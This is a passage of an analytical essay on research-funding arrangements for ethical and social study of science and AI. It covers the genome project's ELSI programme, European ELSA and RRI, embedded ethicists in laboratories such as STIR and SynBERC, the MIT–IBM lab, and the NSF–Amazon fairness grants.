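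Boyer and McEwen describe three occasions on which ELSI work changed what the scientists did. On one of them, in 1995, it emerged that most of the DNA for the first "reference" sequence would come from a single person. The scientists saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI specialists replied that someone might still identify the donor, which would also expose the donor's relatives, and that one person's DNA would represent humanity poorly. Staff and scientists then wrote a protocol for recruiting more donors and obtaining proper consent.

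The second change concerned stored tissue. Researchers had assumed they could use old samples without asking the donors, as long as no names were attached. In 1995, after a meeting that Boyer and McEwen call "sometimes explosive", an ELSI group recommended going back to the donors for consent or getting a formal waiver. Many geneticists objected to the expense and delay, but the recommendations became the basis of much standard practice. A later ELSI study found that most donors were willing to have their samples used again and just wanted to be asked.

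The third was the HapMap Project, which compared genetic variation in several populations. ELSI researchers helped decide which populations to include and how to label them, so that readers would not confuse geographical ancestry with popular ideas of race. They also insisted on consulting each community as well as each donor, which slowed the project and frustrated some geneticists.

In all three cases the changes affected whose DNA scientists used, on what terms, and how they described it. ELSI had no influence over the decision to sequence the genome or the amount of public money that went into it.

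### The dispute of 1996

Nancy Wexler, a clinical psychologist, led the ELSI working group for its first five years. Lori Andrews, a law professor, took over in 1995. In early 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson as head of the genome centre, vetoed a plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned that February. She accused the centre of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without a nomination or a vote.

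The sociologist Troy Duster replaced her temporarily and called for the group to become independent of the centre. He found it "particularly absurd" to spend 95 per cent of the money on sequencing and 5 per cent on the social consequences when scientists were learning to diagnose genetic conditions much faster than doctors were learning to treat them. He suggested a 50:50 split.

Collins denied preventing the group from expressing opinions, but said that it needed "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission". This described the rules accurately. The group was a subcommittee of the agencies' advisory councils, and Hanna notes that all its original members except Wexler served at the pleasure of the centre's director.

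On 30 April 1996 Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to review the arrangement. In its report, published by NHGRI as *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*, the committee found that the working group's task was too broad for one body. It also found that the group sat in the wrong part of government, because agencies whose mission was to map and sequence DNA were a poor base for national policy on insurance or employment. The committee had serious concerns that the group lacked resources and independence, and that staff had not shared essential information with it.

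It recommended dividing the work. A smaller committee would oversee the research grants, NIH would coordinate research ethics across its institutes, and a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services would deal with public policy. The remaining members of the working group resigned, and by 1997 its advisory work had ended.

Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to end a group whose agenda did not suit NIH, or that the review may have moved policy work to committees better placed to do it, such as one on genetic testing that the Secretary chartered in 1998. Boyer and McEwen treat the review as part of routine five-year planning. That is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Collins appointed the review committee about two months after Andrews resigned. But a committee of the House of Representatives had already made the review's main criticism in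 1992, before the quarrel, when it said that the ELSI programmes had no effective way to present policy recommendations. The review could have suited Collins and also been right about the programmes' structure.

The groups that later advised the genome institute analysed its ELSI grants and suggested priorities, a more internal role than the working group's. The law protected the ELSI research money by setting a minimum share, and in 2021 this research received 5.26 per cent of the institute's budget for outside research. A funding rule can therefore survive a dispute that ends the body meant to speak independently about how to use the results.

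### Kitcher's criticism and the case for proximity

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that ELSI paid too much attention to the later social implications of genetics and too little to steering the research itself, according to a summary in *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (Dreiman and Green, 2025). He also held that ELSI's place inside the Genome Project made truly independent criticism impossible. Other critics noticed that the first list of ELSI topics left out the most awkward question, whether the project deserved so much public money.

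Some thought this was deliberate. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett argued that the project's funders supported ELSI on condition that it dealt with consequences and left the science alone. Watson's remarks lend this some support. *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2007) quotes him as saying that the programme "kept us from being attacked". Andrews later reported a more damaging remark, that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". This comes from an opponent of the centre, and Watson may have been joking, since he went on to propose that the former child star Shirley Temple Black head it. Hanna reports that people who had worked closely with him believed he was sincere. He had also insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist who was sceptical of the whole project.

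Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014), in *We have never been ELSI researchers*, complain that critics of ELSI research rarely document their claims. Their example is Langdon Winner, a political theorist who told Congress that people who study the ethics of new technologies tend to ask comfortable questions. The claim is true but trivial if it means that some of them do, and Winner gave no evidence that it applies to ELSI research in general. Zwart and colleagues give counterexamples, such as Lily Kay's highly critical history of the links between molecular genetics and the militarisation of American science.

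This is a good answer to the charge of timidity, but it does not address Kitcher's point about steering. A historian can publish a harshly critical book about a field without changing any of its experiments. The consent rules and the HapMap consultations are better evidence against that point, because in both cases ELSI researchers changed work in progress.

They could do so partly because they were close to the scientists. The 1996 committee doubted that anyone inside the federal government could criticise federal research with complete independence, but it wanted the ELSI grants to stay within the Genome Project to keep them realistically connected to the science. Zwart and colleagues argue that regular contact makes criticism more precise and up to date, since the scientists can respond to drafts and point out mistakes. HapMap supports this, because a group of ELSI researchers had already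 been meeting to discuss genetic variation when the project needed their advice.

Kitcher and the defenders of proximity can both be right, because contact with scientists gave ELSI researchers influence over decisions within a project, while dependence on the project's budget made it harder to question the project itself. Dreiman and Green try to keep the contact and remove the dependence. For research on geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate), they propose a compulsory 5 per cent share of the budget for *independent* ELSI research, but they do not specify who would hold the money. Another approach embeds social researchers in the laboratory, accepting the risk to independence in return for even closer contact.

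### ELSA and Responsible Research and Innovation

The European Union started its own version in 1994 under the name ELSA, for ethical, legal and social aspects. "Aspects" replaced "implications", which suggested that the science came first and its effects on society followed, so that researchers could examine the science as well. Several countries adopted both the idea and the American practice of reserving part of the budget for it, as the figures from Dolan and colleagues and from Zwart and colleagues show.

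| Programme | Share reserved for ethical, legal and social research |
|---|---|
| NIH genome research, United States | 3% at first, 5% from 1991, at least 5% by law since 1993 |
| Department of Energy genome research, United States | 3% |
| Dutch government funding for genomics, 2001 | 4% of €189 million |
| Netherlands Genomics Initiative, from 2004 | 5% |
| Norway's BIOTEK2021 and NANO2021 | 2–5% |

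The Dutch money paid for a €25 million Centre for Society and Genomics, which ran about 50 projects, nearly all with genomics laboratories. Zwart and colleagues think ELSA developed a recognisable style of research, but they also list its weaknesses. Genome scientists often helped decide which problems the ELSA researchers would study. Most of the attention went to privacy, patient autonomy and health risks, which left less for farming, industry and global justice. Zwart and colleagues were involved in ELSA themselves, and they based their assessment on what others had written about it and did not measure what the projects achieved.

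Around 2010, European officials began to promote a different label, Responsible Research and Innovation (RRI). René von Schomberg, its best-known advocate at the European Commission, defined it as a process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another, so that new products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. RRI became a theme throughout Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020, and covered public engagement, open access, gender, ethics and science education.

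Von Schomberg said that RRI, unlike ELSA, treated ethics as a stimulus to innovation rather than an obstacle. Zwart and colleagues call this a caricature of ELSA, which had also tried to influence technologies early on. In their view, RRI's new elements were its emphasis on jobs and competitiveness and its closer collaboration with industry. The Dutch RRI programme, for example, funded research in partnership with companies, and its latest call for proposals restricted the eligible subjects and listed the issues to be addressed within each. Funding for the genomics centre was about to run out at the time. Dutch researchers, who had once had a reserved fund and considerable freedom to choose their questions, now had to work with industrial partners and compete for money to study prescribed issues.

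RRI has since lost prominence. Peter Novitzky and colleagues examined Horizon 2020 in a 2020 article in *Science* and concluded that the EU had promoted RRI in principle but had not implemented it well. Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, has no separate equivalent of "Science with and for Society", the programme that had managed RRI. The older ELSA label has returned in Dutch AI research, where "ELSA Labs" bring together universities, companies, public bodies and citizens.

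### A fixed share for AI research?

In *An ELSI for AI* (2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson proposes that AI follow the genomics example. She begins with recent harms, including the case of a 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025), a commentary on the proposal, Nelson wants community engagement at the centre of the programme. That would correct a weakness of the original ELSI programme. Hanna observed that only people with the training to write a grant application could influence its research agenda.

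Nelson's proposal assumes that the AI field has not yet adopted a set-aside. The agreements at Imperial, Cambridge and Washington have no published share reserved for ethical or social research, although an unpublished contract somewhere may contain one. OpenAI's 2023 pledge of a share of its computing power to safety research resembled a set-aside, but the company was promising its own resources, and no law or outside partner could enforce the pledge.

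The comparison with genomics is weakest on oversight, because the genome project used public money. Congress could write the 5 per cent into law, question officials about it and read the accounts. Anyone can check that the genome institute spent about $23 million of $437 million on ethical, legal and social research in 2021. The partners in a company-funded laboratory often keep the total budget secret, as the Imperial lab's do, so outsiders cannot verify that 5 per cent was set aside.

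A private funder can support such work without being legally required to. The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health spent more than $450 million on 44 projects against diseases of the poor, and in 2005 it awarded a separate grant for an ethical, social and cultural programme. Singer and colleagues, who ran this programme, advised 24 of the projects in its first year. They helped one team choose a site in Mexico for caged trials of genetically modified mosquitoes. The teams on the other 20 projects said they needed no advice for the time being, and the programme could not require them to take it. Unlike a company, a foundation has no product whose sales might suffer from an unwelcome finding.

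NIH was not a neutral funder either, since it wanted patients to accept genetic tests and volunteers to join studies. But ELSI researchers could interview those patients and volunteers without needing a company's records. Research on how people use an AI product often depends on such records, so a reserved budget would achieve little unless researchers also had a right to see them.

Reserving a percentage is also harder in smaller projects, and what the percentage is taken from can matter far more than the percentage itself. The Genome Project was expected to cost about $3 billion, so a small percentage could support a whole field. The Imperial lab plans about a dozen doctoral places, and 5 per cent of them would be 0.6 of a student. But 5 per cent of the roughly $40 million that Thomson Reuters spent on developing Thomson would be $2 million, twenty times Google's gift to the companion-chatbot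 study in Washington.

The definition of what counts toward the reserved share also matters. The Human Genome Project's grants for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) did not pay for better sequencing machines, but in AI research a single share for "safety and societal impact" could all be spent on reliability tests. Societal impact would need its own share.

Publicly co-funded programmes come closest to the genomics model, because the agency can make a reserved share a condition of funding and publish the accounts. Where a company pays for everything, the contract, rather than a law, would have to set the requirement. It would need to specify which budget the percentage applies to and what spending counts towards it, and let someone the company cannot dismiss choose the projects.

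## Putting social researchers and ethicists inside technical laboratories

A reserved budget guarantees that somebody studies the social side of a technology, but that person may never meet the engineers. Joint laboratories commonly bring them together in one of two ways. Some run a separate societal strand alongside their technical projects, as the Imperial lab plans to do. The strand can study subjects as broad as wages, but its findings may not reach the engineers. Other laboratories have an embedded researcher, a social scientist or ethicist who works in a technical team while it is making its decisions. This researcher talks to the engineers constantly, but mostly about choices that the engineers are free to make.

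### Shared prosperity at the MIT–IBM lab

In September 2017 IBM promised $240 million over ten years for the MIT–IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint laboratory with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIT News' *IBM and MIT to pursue joint research in artificial intelligence, establish new* lists four themes: algorithms, hardware and quantum computing, applications in industry, and "advancing shared prosperity through AI". The last theme covered AI's economic implications and ways to bring its benefits to more people, countries and businesses. The partners announced no budget for any single theme. MIT and IBM scientists were to propose projects in an open call, so the lab would work on shared prosperity only if scientists proposed such projects and the lab chose them.

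The lab received 253 proposals and awarded 83 grants in its first two years, according to a university report (MIT, 2019). The report's three examples of questions under study concern better algorithms, quantum computing for machine learning, and the security of medical data. Shared prosperity is the only theme without an example. One early project used insurance records to help doctors prescribe opioids more safely, which has an obvious social purpose but is not research on the effects of AI.

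Research on jobs did follow. *The Future of Work* (Fleming, Clarke and colleagues, 2019) analysed 170 million US online job adverts from 2010 to 2017 to see how the tasks within occupations were changing. It was largely a company study, because Fleming was IBM's chief economist and most of his co-authors also worked there. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, joined them as a co-author on a 2020 conference paper from the same research.

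The lab also paid for *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of when a business would save money by using computer vision in place of a worker. One example is a bakery with five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 per cent of their work checking ingredients by eye. Automating the checks would save roughly $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost to build and run. Of the wages paid for 414 visual tasks in American businesses outside farming, only 23 per cent went to work that was worth automating at the costs of the time. Svanberg and colleagues concluded that job losses from AI would be substantial but gradual, though cheaper systems or shared services could speed them up.

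This is the kind of research the partners had promised, and it helps governments judge how long they have to retrain people. But it was a small part of the lab's output. MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab*, a retrospective, lists more than 210 projects, 1,500 articles and 61 patent disclosures, but doesn't divide them by theme. The lab may have funded other work on the economy, but none of the eleven projects showcased in MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) is a study of AI's economic or social effects. The closest thing in the report is research by Jessy Han, a doctoral student, on racial disparities in reoffending. Han was examining the influence of COMPAS, a widely used algorithm that scores how likely people are to commit another crime.

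Safety research did better. Several projects in the same report address reliability, for example by measuring when a language model's answers can be trusted or teaching people when to ignore an AI assistant. IBM can use such methods in its own models and has used at least one.

In April 2026 the partners renamed the laboratory the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab. *The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab launches to shape the future of AI*, by the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and IBM, lists AI, algorithms and quantum computing as the three focus areas. The agenda still includes reliability, transparency and trust as qualities of AI systems for businesses, but shared prosperity is no longer a theme. The research news from the summer and autumn of 2026 on the lab's new home page, *AI, algorithms, and quantum for real-world impact*, is about surgery, robots and three-dimensional design.

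The partners have not explained the omission. One likely reason is that technical projects became much more useful to IBM. In IBM Research's *IBM charts a new research path with MIT*, the lab's IBM director, David Cox, says that much of the early work felt speculative, whereas now "you can draw a straight line" from the research to what customers use. A study of wages does not lead to a product in this way. MIT still works on the subject, and its economics department set up a centre on inequality and the future of work with money from a foundation, according to WordDisk's *MIT Department of Economics to launch James M. and Cathleen D. Stone* (2025). But the subject no longer has a named place in the programme that IBM pays for. Because the theme never had a fixed share of the money, the partners could let it lapse without breaking a promise.

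### Fisher's method

Embedding starts from a much smaller unit, the individual research decision. Erik Fisher developed his version during 33 months in a nanotechnology engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. American law had called for researchers to integrate social considerations into nanotechnology, and Fisher wanted to find out how. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a summary of the study, he tried only to make the engineers aware that they could decide differently, but one of them altered several decisions as a result.

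Fisher then moved to Arizona State University and set up the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR), with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), to see whether a shorter version would work elsewhere. It went as follows:

1. A doctoral student from the social sciences or humanities joined a laboratory, ideally for 12 weeks, and learned enough of the science to follow the work.
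2. The student watched for a moment when a researcher had to choose something, and the two of them filled in a sheet with four boxes. "Opportunity" was the choice to be made, "considerations" were the factors that bore on it, "alternatives" were the other available courses of action, and "outcomes" recorded what the researcher decided.
3. They repeated the exercise regularly, and the student reported observations back to the laboratory.
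4. The laboratory's researchers decided whether to change anything.

The repetition was necessary because many scientists did not at first believe they were making choices. One laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a STIR student, "We don't really make decisions around here" (Fisher and Guston 2012, *STIR*). At the end of one exercise, a member of the same laboratory said, "I guess this really is a decision!"

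The anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, who took part in the project, describes Fisher's standard example in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*. In Colorado, a doctoral researcher mentioned that an experimental material was "messy". The laboratory director had specified only that material, so it had not seemed like a choice. Fisher asked what else the researcher could use and what would count for or against it. They first discussed the material's experimental drawback and later also considered the environment. After some weeks they settled on a substitute that was better for both the experiment and the environment, and the whole laboratory took up a new line of inquiry.

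An embedded researcher could influence this decision because the person at the bench could propose the change, the director could approve it, and nobody had to give up a good result to protect the environment.

### What changed in the laboratories

Fisher's final report to the NSF, which Grantome reproduces, covers 30 studies in 13 countries. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields, so the evidence comes from outside AI. Researchers came to see their work differently in 93 per cent of the studies, and the students recorded a practical change in procedures or research direction in 66 per cent.

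The students were free to depart from the method, and some did. Fisher's percentages imply these counts:

| Use of the four-box sheet to guide discussion | Studies | Studies with a recorded change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

The difference is striking, but the sheet may not have caused all of it. Students chose how much to use it, and regular sessions were presumably easier to arrange in laboratories already open to new ideas. The sheet also recorded decisions, so frequent users had more chances to notice a change.

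The comparison laboratories do not solve this problem. Each of the project's ten core students worked in two laboratories in similar fields but different places, such as a genetics laboratory in Canada and another in Britain. Comparing the two can show the influence of national policy or local habits, but not what would have happened without an embedded researcher, because both laboratories had one. Scientists change their materials and procedures all the time, so some of the 20 laboratories would probably have changed something anyway.

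Fisher and Guston's examples give a better idea of what the changes were like:

- A researcher had been throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste. He first called the discussion about it "a waste of time", but soon stopped doing so and called a meeting on whether they were hazardous. The group could not settle the question.
- A scientist studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates switched from the wet part of the cycle to the dry part, where they did.
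- Several members of a biology laboratory began wearing their lab coats again after a presentation about safety.
- A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients.

Fisher also reports that one laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. He presents such gains as proof that social reflection and good science support each other. However, the headline figure counts both faster processes and safer waste disposal as changes in practice. Fisher's summary does not separate the two, so it is hard to tell whether embedding makes research more responsible.

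A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. He thought the changes that lasted were those that fitted the graduate student's own reasons for doing the research.

Fisher's approach has been tried inside at least one company. Steven Flipse, a Dutch researcher associated with STIR, and two colleagues used it with industrial biotechnology researchers and published the results in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in 2013. The changes they reported were in attitude. Afterwards the participants were more aware of the social and ethical aspects of their work, and all of them regarded thinking about these aspects as part of their job. Flipse and his colleagues suggested linking these aspects to the indicators a company uses to measure innovation, which would give researchers a reason to keep considering them after the embedded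 researcher has left.

### The choice of product

Stavrianakis took the four-box sheet to a laboratory in Basel that engineered biological processes for making valuable chemicals. A researcher there, whom he calls Giovanni, was improving a way to produce the precursor of an antibiotic. The drug could treat some resistant infections, but nobody could yet make it cheaply enough.

They used the sheet to consider how to bring the drug to market. Under "considerations", Giovanni said that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, though more might do so once resistance became serious. Under "alternatives", he suggested making enough of the substance for clinical trials and then looking for a pharmaceutical partner. He could also approach cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne. A project that had started as a response to a global health problem might end up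 as a skin treatment. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

In this case, the discussion was accurate about the problem but did not change it. Giovanni already knew why antibiotics attracted little money, and he could not make them more profitable. That was up to the companies' investment committees and the governments and health services that buy medicines. An embedded researcher who wanted to influence the choice of product would have had to work with one of these groups.

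Stavrianakis objects to the method's limited reach, and also argues that it made the social scientist useful mainly for helping scientists do what they already wanted to do. At a workshop in 2010, another participant presented cases in which researchers had reflected on the values behind their work. One had chosen a mouse gene over a human one because the source of the gene was "a bit ethical". Fisher wanted to know what had come of such reflection, and said he cared if there were consequences.

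The criticism is partly justified, since a test of practical consequences favours improvements that a laboratory will readily accept. But the researcher who stopped putting nanomaterials in the rubbish did so even though it did not help his experiments, and he complained that the discussion slowed him down. Fisher was also open about the compromise. He told his students that scientists were "highly autonomous", and he thought outside attempts to control them had been ineffective.

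### SynBERC

Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett, the anthropologists who had criticised the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, wanted more influence than Fisher did. In 2006 the NSF began funding SynBERC, a centre for synthetic biology, which engineers living cells to do new things. Jay Keasling of the University of California, Berkeley, headed it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, the NSF asked Rabinow and Bennett to design a new way for the human sciences to work with biology.

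The anthropologists called their strand "human practices". On their group's OpenWetWare page, *Rabinow lab*, they committed to shaping the work with the biologists from the beginning. They wrote in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* that collaboration requires "more than observation and advice". They expected to help decide which problems the centre should work on, a question that Fisher's students were supposed to leave to the scientists.

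The arrangement broke down within about five years. By 2011 Rabinow no longer led the strand, and *The New York Times* reported on the quarrel that October. Rabinow and Bennett blamed unequal power, saying that the biologists ran the centre and could carry on without the anthropologists. They also said that the anthropologists' questions about security and the purpose of the research met with indifference. The other side complained that Rabinow's group had not supplied the practical work on safety and security that the centre needed.

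Both accounts come from people involved in the dispute, but they are compatible. A centre whose funding depends on regular reviews needs safety procedures it can show to the reviewers. Rabinow and Bennett had come to question what the centre was for, and had said from the start that advice and oversight were not enough. It seems nobody had settled beforehand which of these jobs they were there to do, or what would happen if the biologists disagreed with them.

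SynBERC continued its work on social questions after Rabinow's time there, apparently with a more practical purpose. The successes listed under "Policy and Practices" in the centre's anniversary brochure, *Ten years at the genesis of synthetic biology*, concern responsible leadership and the protection of health and the environment.

The contrast with STIR suggests a trade-off between being welcome in a laboratory and having a say in the purpose of its research, although one failed collaboration cannot establish it. Fisher's students asked for very little and scientists generally welcomed them, but they seldom influenced the purpose of the research. Rabinow and Bennett asked for a say in that purpose and lost their position. They might have kept it if their contract had given them a vote on the centre's projects or a budget that the biologists did not control.

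### Embedded ethics in AI projects

The best-known recent attempt to embed ethicists in AI research comes from the Technical University of Munich, which also received Facebook's gift for research on AI ethics. In 2020 Stuart McLennan, Alena Buyx and colleagues proposed in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that ethicists join AI development teams and work with them throughout a project. They were thinking especially of medicine, where a team may choose the training data and the intended users long before an ethics committee sees the product.

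A later paper by Theresa Willem and colleagues, *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (2024), describes nine methods that the Munich researchers and their partners have used in healthcare AI projects. Some resemble Fisher's, such as observing and interviewing engineers at work. Others include interviewing patients and other affected groups, or checking the data and the model for bias. These other methods partly address a weakness of STIR, in which the student questioned the scientists but did not represent the people affected by the results.

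The evidence that these methods work is mostly the embedded researchers' own experience. Willem and colleagues chose the nine methods because they had found them helpful. Their choice is useful to anyone planning a similar project, but an ethicist may find a workshop helpful, and the engineers may enjoy it, without anyone changing the software. The Munich researchers did not compare their projects with similar ones that had no ethicist, so it is unclear how much the ethicists influenced the designs.

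A project at the luxury goods company LVMH has the same limitation. LVMH has more than 50 business units, which develop and use AI largely independently. In 2024 it asked Stanford University researchers to assess whether the units were following the group's principles for responsible AI. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment, which used written questions, interviews and company documents. The researchers were visitors rather than embedded in the company, and LVMH chose which algorithms they assessed, giving priority to those it used often or considered risky. Several of the paper's authors work for LVMH. The paper reports that the company used the findings to develop its strategy and procedures during the project, which is a more concrete result than a change in attitude. But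 this is a change in how LVMH governs its AI, and customers would notice a difference only if the algorithms changed too.

Design changes should be easier to verify in AI than in a chemistry laboratory, because software teams routinely keep dated versions of their code, data and test results. An outside evaluator could compare these with the embedded researcher's notes to see whether a change followed a particular conversation. Randomly assigning ethicists to some teams would give stronger evidence, and a large company has enough teams to do this.

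An embedded researcher at the Imperial lab, for example, might ask where the queries in a test of a legal chatbot come from. If lawyers wrote them all, the test would probably miss the confused and incomplete questions of people who have never dealt with a court. The team could add queries from a legal advice centre within weeks, and both versions of the test would be on file. But Thomson Reuters decides whether to offer the chatbot to people who cannot afford a lawyer, and at what price. An ethicist who sits with the doctoral students would need access to the company's product managers to influence that decision.

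## Company money distributed by an independent body

An ethicist inside a company's laboratory depends on the company for access to people and data, and often for a salary. Arm's-length funding reduces this dependence because a separate body, such as a public research agency, decides who gets the company's money.

The separation can be more or less complete. A company with no vote on applications may still have helped to choose the subject, or may pay its share under a contract that it can end. Six questions help to establish how much control the company has kept:

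1. Who writes the call for proposals? The call settles which subjects researchers can apply to study, before anyone judges an application.
2. Who selects the projects? A company that does so can favour friendly researchers and turn down critics.
3. Who owns the results? The company may get rights that its competitors do not have.
4. Who can block publication? Even a delay may keep a finding out of the debate about a new law or product.
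5. Who can stop payment? The possibility can make researchers cautious even if nobody ever uses it.
6. Who sees unpublished work? A company that learns of a damaging result early has time to prepare a reply or put pressure on the researchers.

### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Researchers who work on fairness in AI study whether systems treat some groups of people worse than others, and how to prevent it. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and Amazon began a joint programme on the subject. Henry Kautz, who headed the NSF division in charge, expected each partner to pay about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias*.

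In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) planned six to nine awards of $750,000 to $1.25 million each, for up to three years. In the last call, NSF (2021) reduced the range to between $600,000 and $1 million and planned 10 to 12 awards. NSF (2022) then announced up to $9.5 million for 13 projects. The first two rounds had supported 21 projects.

NSF issued the calls, but they are written on behalf of both partners and do not show who drafted which parts. The suggested topics included ways to detect bias in a running system, ways to explain an algorithm's decisions, and proofs that certain definitions of fairness contradict each other. Every project had to "show computational innovation", and its leader had to have expertise in computer science. A labour economist without that expertise could join a team but not lead one. A study of whether employers should use hiring software at all would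 have been ineligible unless it also produced a new computing method. By 2021 the call listed sociology and economics as relevant disciplines and mentioned participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it, but projects still had to show computational innovation.

NSF chose the projects through its normal peer review, in which an NSF officer usually consults three to ten outside experts. Amazon could not take part in the review, observe it or read the proposals. It received only totals, such as the number of proposals in each rating category. After choosing the winners, NSF gave Amazon their names, institutions and budgets so that the company could pay its share. Under the 2021 call, a professor with a part-time post at Amazon could apply only if the university was the main employer and the professor took part purely as a university employee.

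The terms also limited what Amazon could learn during a project. It could ask for reports, telephone calls and visits, but NSF told researchers to leave out anything that was not public. Amazon's staff could advise a project only if the researchers asked or agreed, and the researchers did not have to follow the advice. They did have to attend regular meetings with government and industry in Washington and Seattle, Amazon's home city. Keeping unpublished results out of two days of conversation with funders takes more care than keeping them out of a written report.

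Amazon did better on ownership. Researchers could patent their inventions, but they had to give NSF and Amazon a free worldwide licence, which each could extend to others. They also had to release their code under permissive licences such as BSD or Apache, which let a company build the code into a product without publishing that product's code. NSF ruled out the GNU General Public License and similar licences, which require anyone who distributes modified software to share it on the same terms. Both partners had to agree to any exceptions. Amazon's competitors could also use the published code, but they had no automatic right to the patents.

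None of these terms allowed Amazon to block a paper. Researchers had to publish all their results promptly, but they could hold back data and software that described an invention until they had applied for a patent.

The arrangement's weak point was that Amazon paid its share to projects directly. Each project had a grant from NSF and a separate contract or gift from Amazon, and each partner managed its award "at its own discretion". Applicants submitted a single budget and learned only after selection how much of it Amazon would fund. Amazon could not choose the researchers, but it could apparently stop paying them, and NSF had not promised to replace the money.

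### Who framed the research

Amazon had a particular interest in the subject in 2019. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that MIT researchers had found Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service, unreliable at identifying the sex of people with darker skin in some situations. Amazon disputed these findings. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police photographs.

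NSF wrote that the funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems", which assumes a result before anyone has done the research. A project might instead find that some kind of system is unfair however carefully engineers build it, and that the public would be right to reject it. The terms did not prevent researchers from publishing such a finding, but an applicant who expected one might have wondered how well the proposal fitted the call.

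The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler criticised the programme that May in a *Nature* article, *Don't let industry write the rules for AI* (Benkler, 2019). He accepted that companies should contribute to the debate about AI but argued that they should lose their power to decide how researchers approach the social effects of AI products. He also argued that organisations that work on fair and beneficial AI should be publicly funded, subject to peer review and open to civil society.

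AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* reports that Benkler also thought growing mistrust of technology companies gave governments leverage. He wanted them to use it to make the companies put data into protected databases for publicly funded researchers to study. Under the NSF programme's 2019 terms, Amazon might lend researchers software or computing infrastructure, but it did not promise them records of how its own systems treated customers or job applicants. By 2021, the only software on offer was already publicly available.

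NSF told AIwire in a reply that Amazon had no part in selecting proposals, that the research would produce open tools, data sets and publications, and that Amazon's researchers could take part only with the awardees' consent. It added that partnerships with industry give university researchers real problems to work on and help move published results into use.

This is a good answer to the fear that Amazon would pick the winners, but Benkler's complaint was about framing. NSF did not explain who chose fairness as the subject, why projects had to be computational, or why they should broaden acceptance of AI. Amazon may not have been responsible for these choices. NSF described its partnerships as a way of "ensuring American leadership in science and engineering research", and an agency with that aim could well want people to accept AI even if no company prompted it to. If so, public funding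 alone would not have produced the more sceptical research that Benkler wanted.

Nicholas Weber of the University of Washington raised a different objection, telling VentureBeat that the arrangement let Amazon "piggyback on the NSF's peer review process", which many researchers consider the best there is. The company would get some of NSF's credibility along with the research. Weber proposed that Amazon simply give the money to NSF. VentureBeat itself compared the arrangement to the tobacco industry's sponsorship of medical science.

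A single grant from NSF would have been a better design. Researchers would have had no contract with Amazon, no reports to write for it and no reason to worry that it might stop paying. Amazon would have lost its patent licence unless NSF negotiated one, and it might also have lost the mention of its name in the programme's title. It is hard to know whether Amazon would still have paid $10 million.

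### What the programme paid for

Brookings' *How the National Science Foundation is taking on fairness in AI*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, found no reason to believe that the partnership had compromised NSF's independence. Brookings discloses that it receives donations from both NSF and Amazon. None of the grant holders contacted for the commentary had concerns about the selection process, but people who have just won grants seldom have such concerns. The commentary also noted the language about acceptance and said that large technology companies would benefit enormously if the public trusted AI more.

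The projects themselves are better evidence. In one, researchers asked members of the public which definition of fairness suited an algorithm for bail decisions. Respondents slightly preferred equal false positive rates across two racial groups to equal accuracy, where a false positive is a person kept in jail unnecessarily before trial. COMPAS, the algorithm for predicting reoffending, was similarly accurate across racial groups but produced more false positives for black defendants. In another project, researchers tested whether users of an online service could pool records of how it had treated them to discover discrimination that no single user could see. Researchers could use that method to investigate Amazon as easily as any other company.

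Researchers at New York University worked on a tool to find bias in prosecutors' decisions. The 2022 awards included projects on risk scores in juvenile justice, the care of critically ill patients, and speech recognition for a wider range of speakers. Brookings argues that company-funded research may leave out topics such as fairness in government, and Amazon would have had no obvious reason to choose the juvenile justice project itself. One award, for work on algorithms for fair auctions, pricing and marketing, was closer to Amazon's business. None of the 13 titles from 2022 concerns employment, although an earlier project dealt with bias in hiring.

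So NSF's control over selection probably widened the range of projects, but all of them fell within a call for research on technical ways to make AI fairer.

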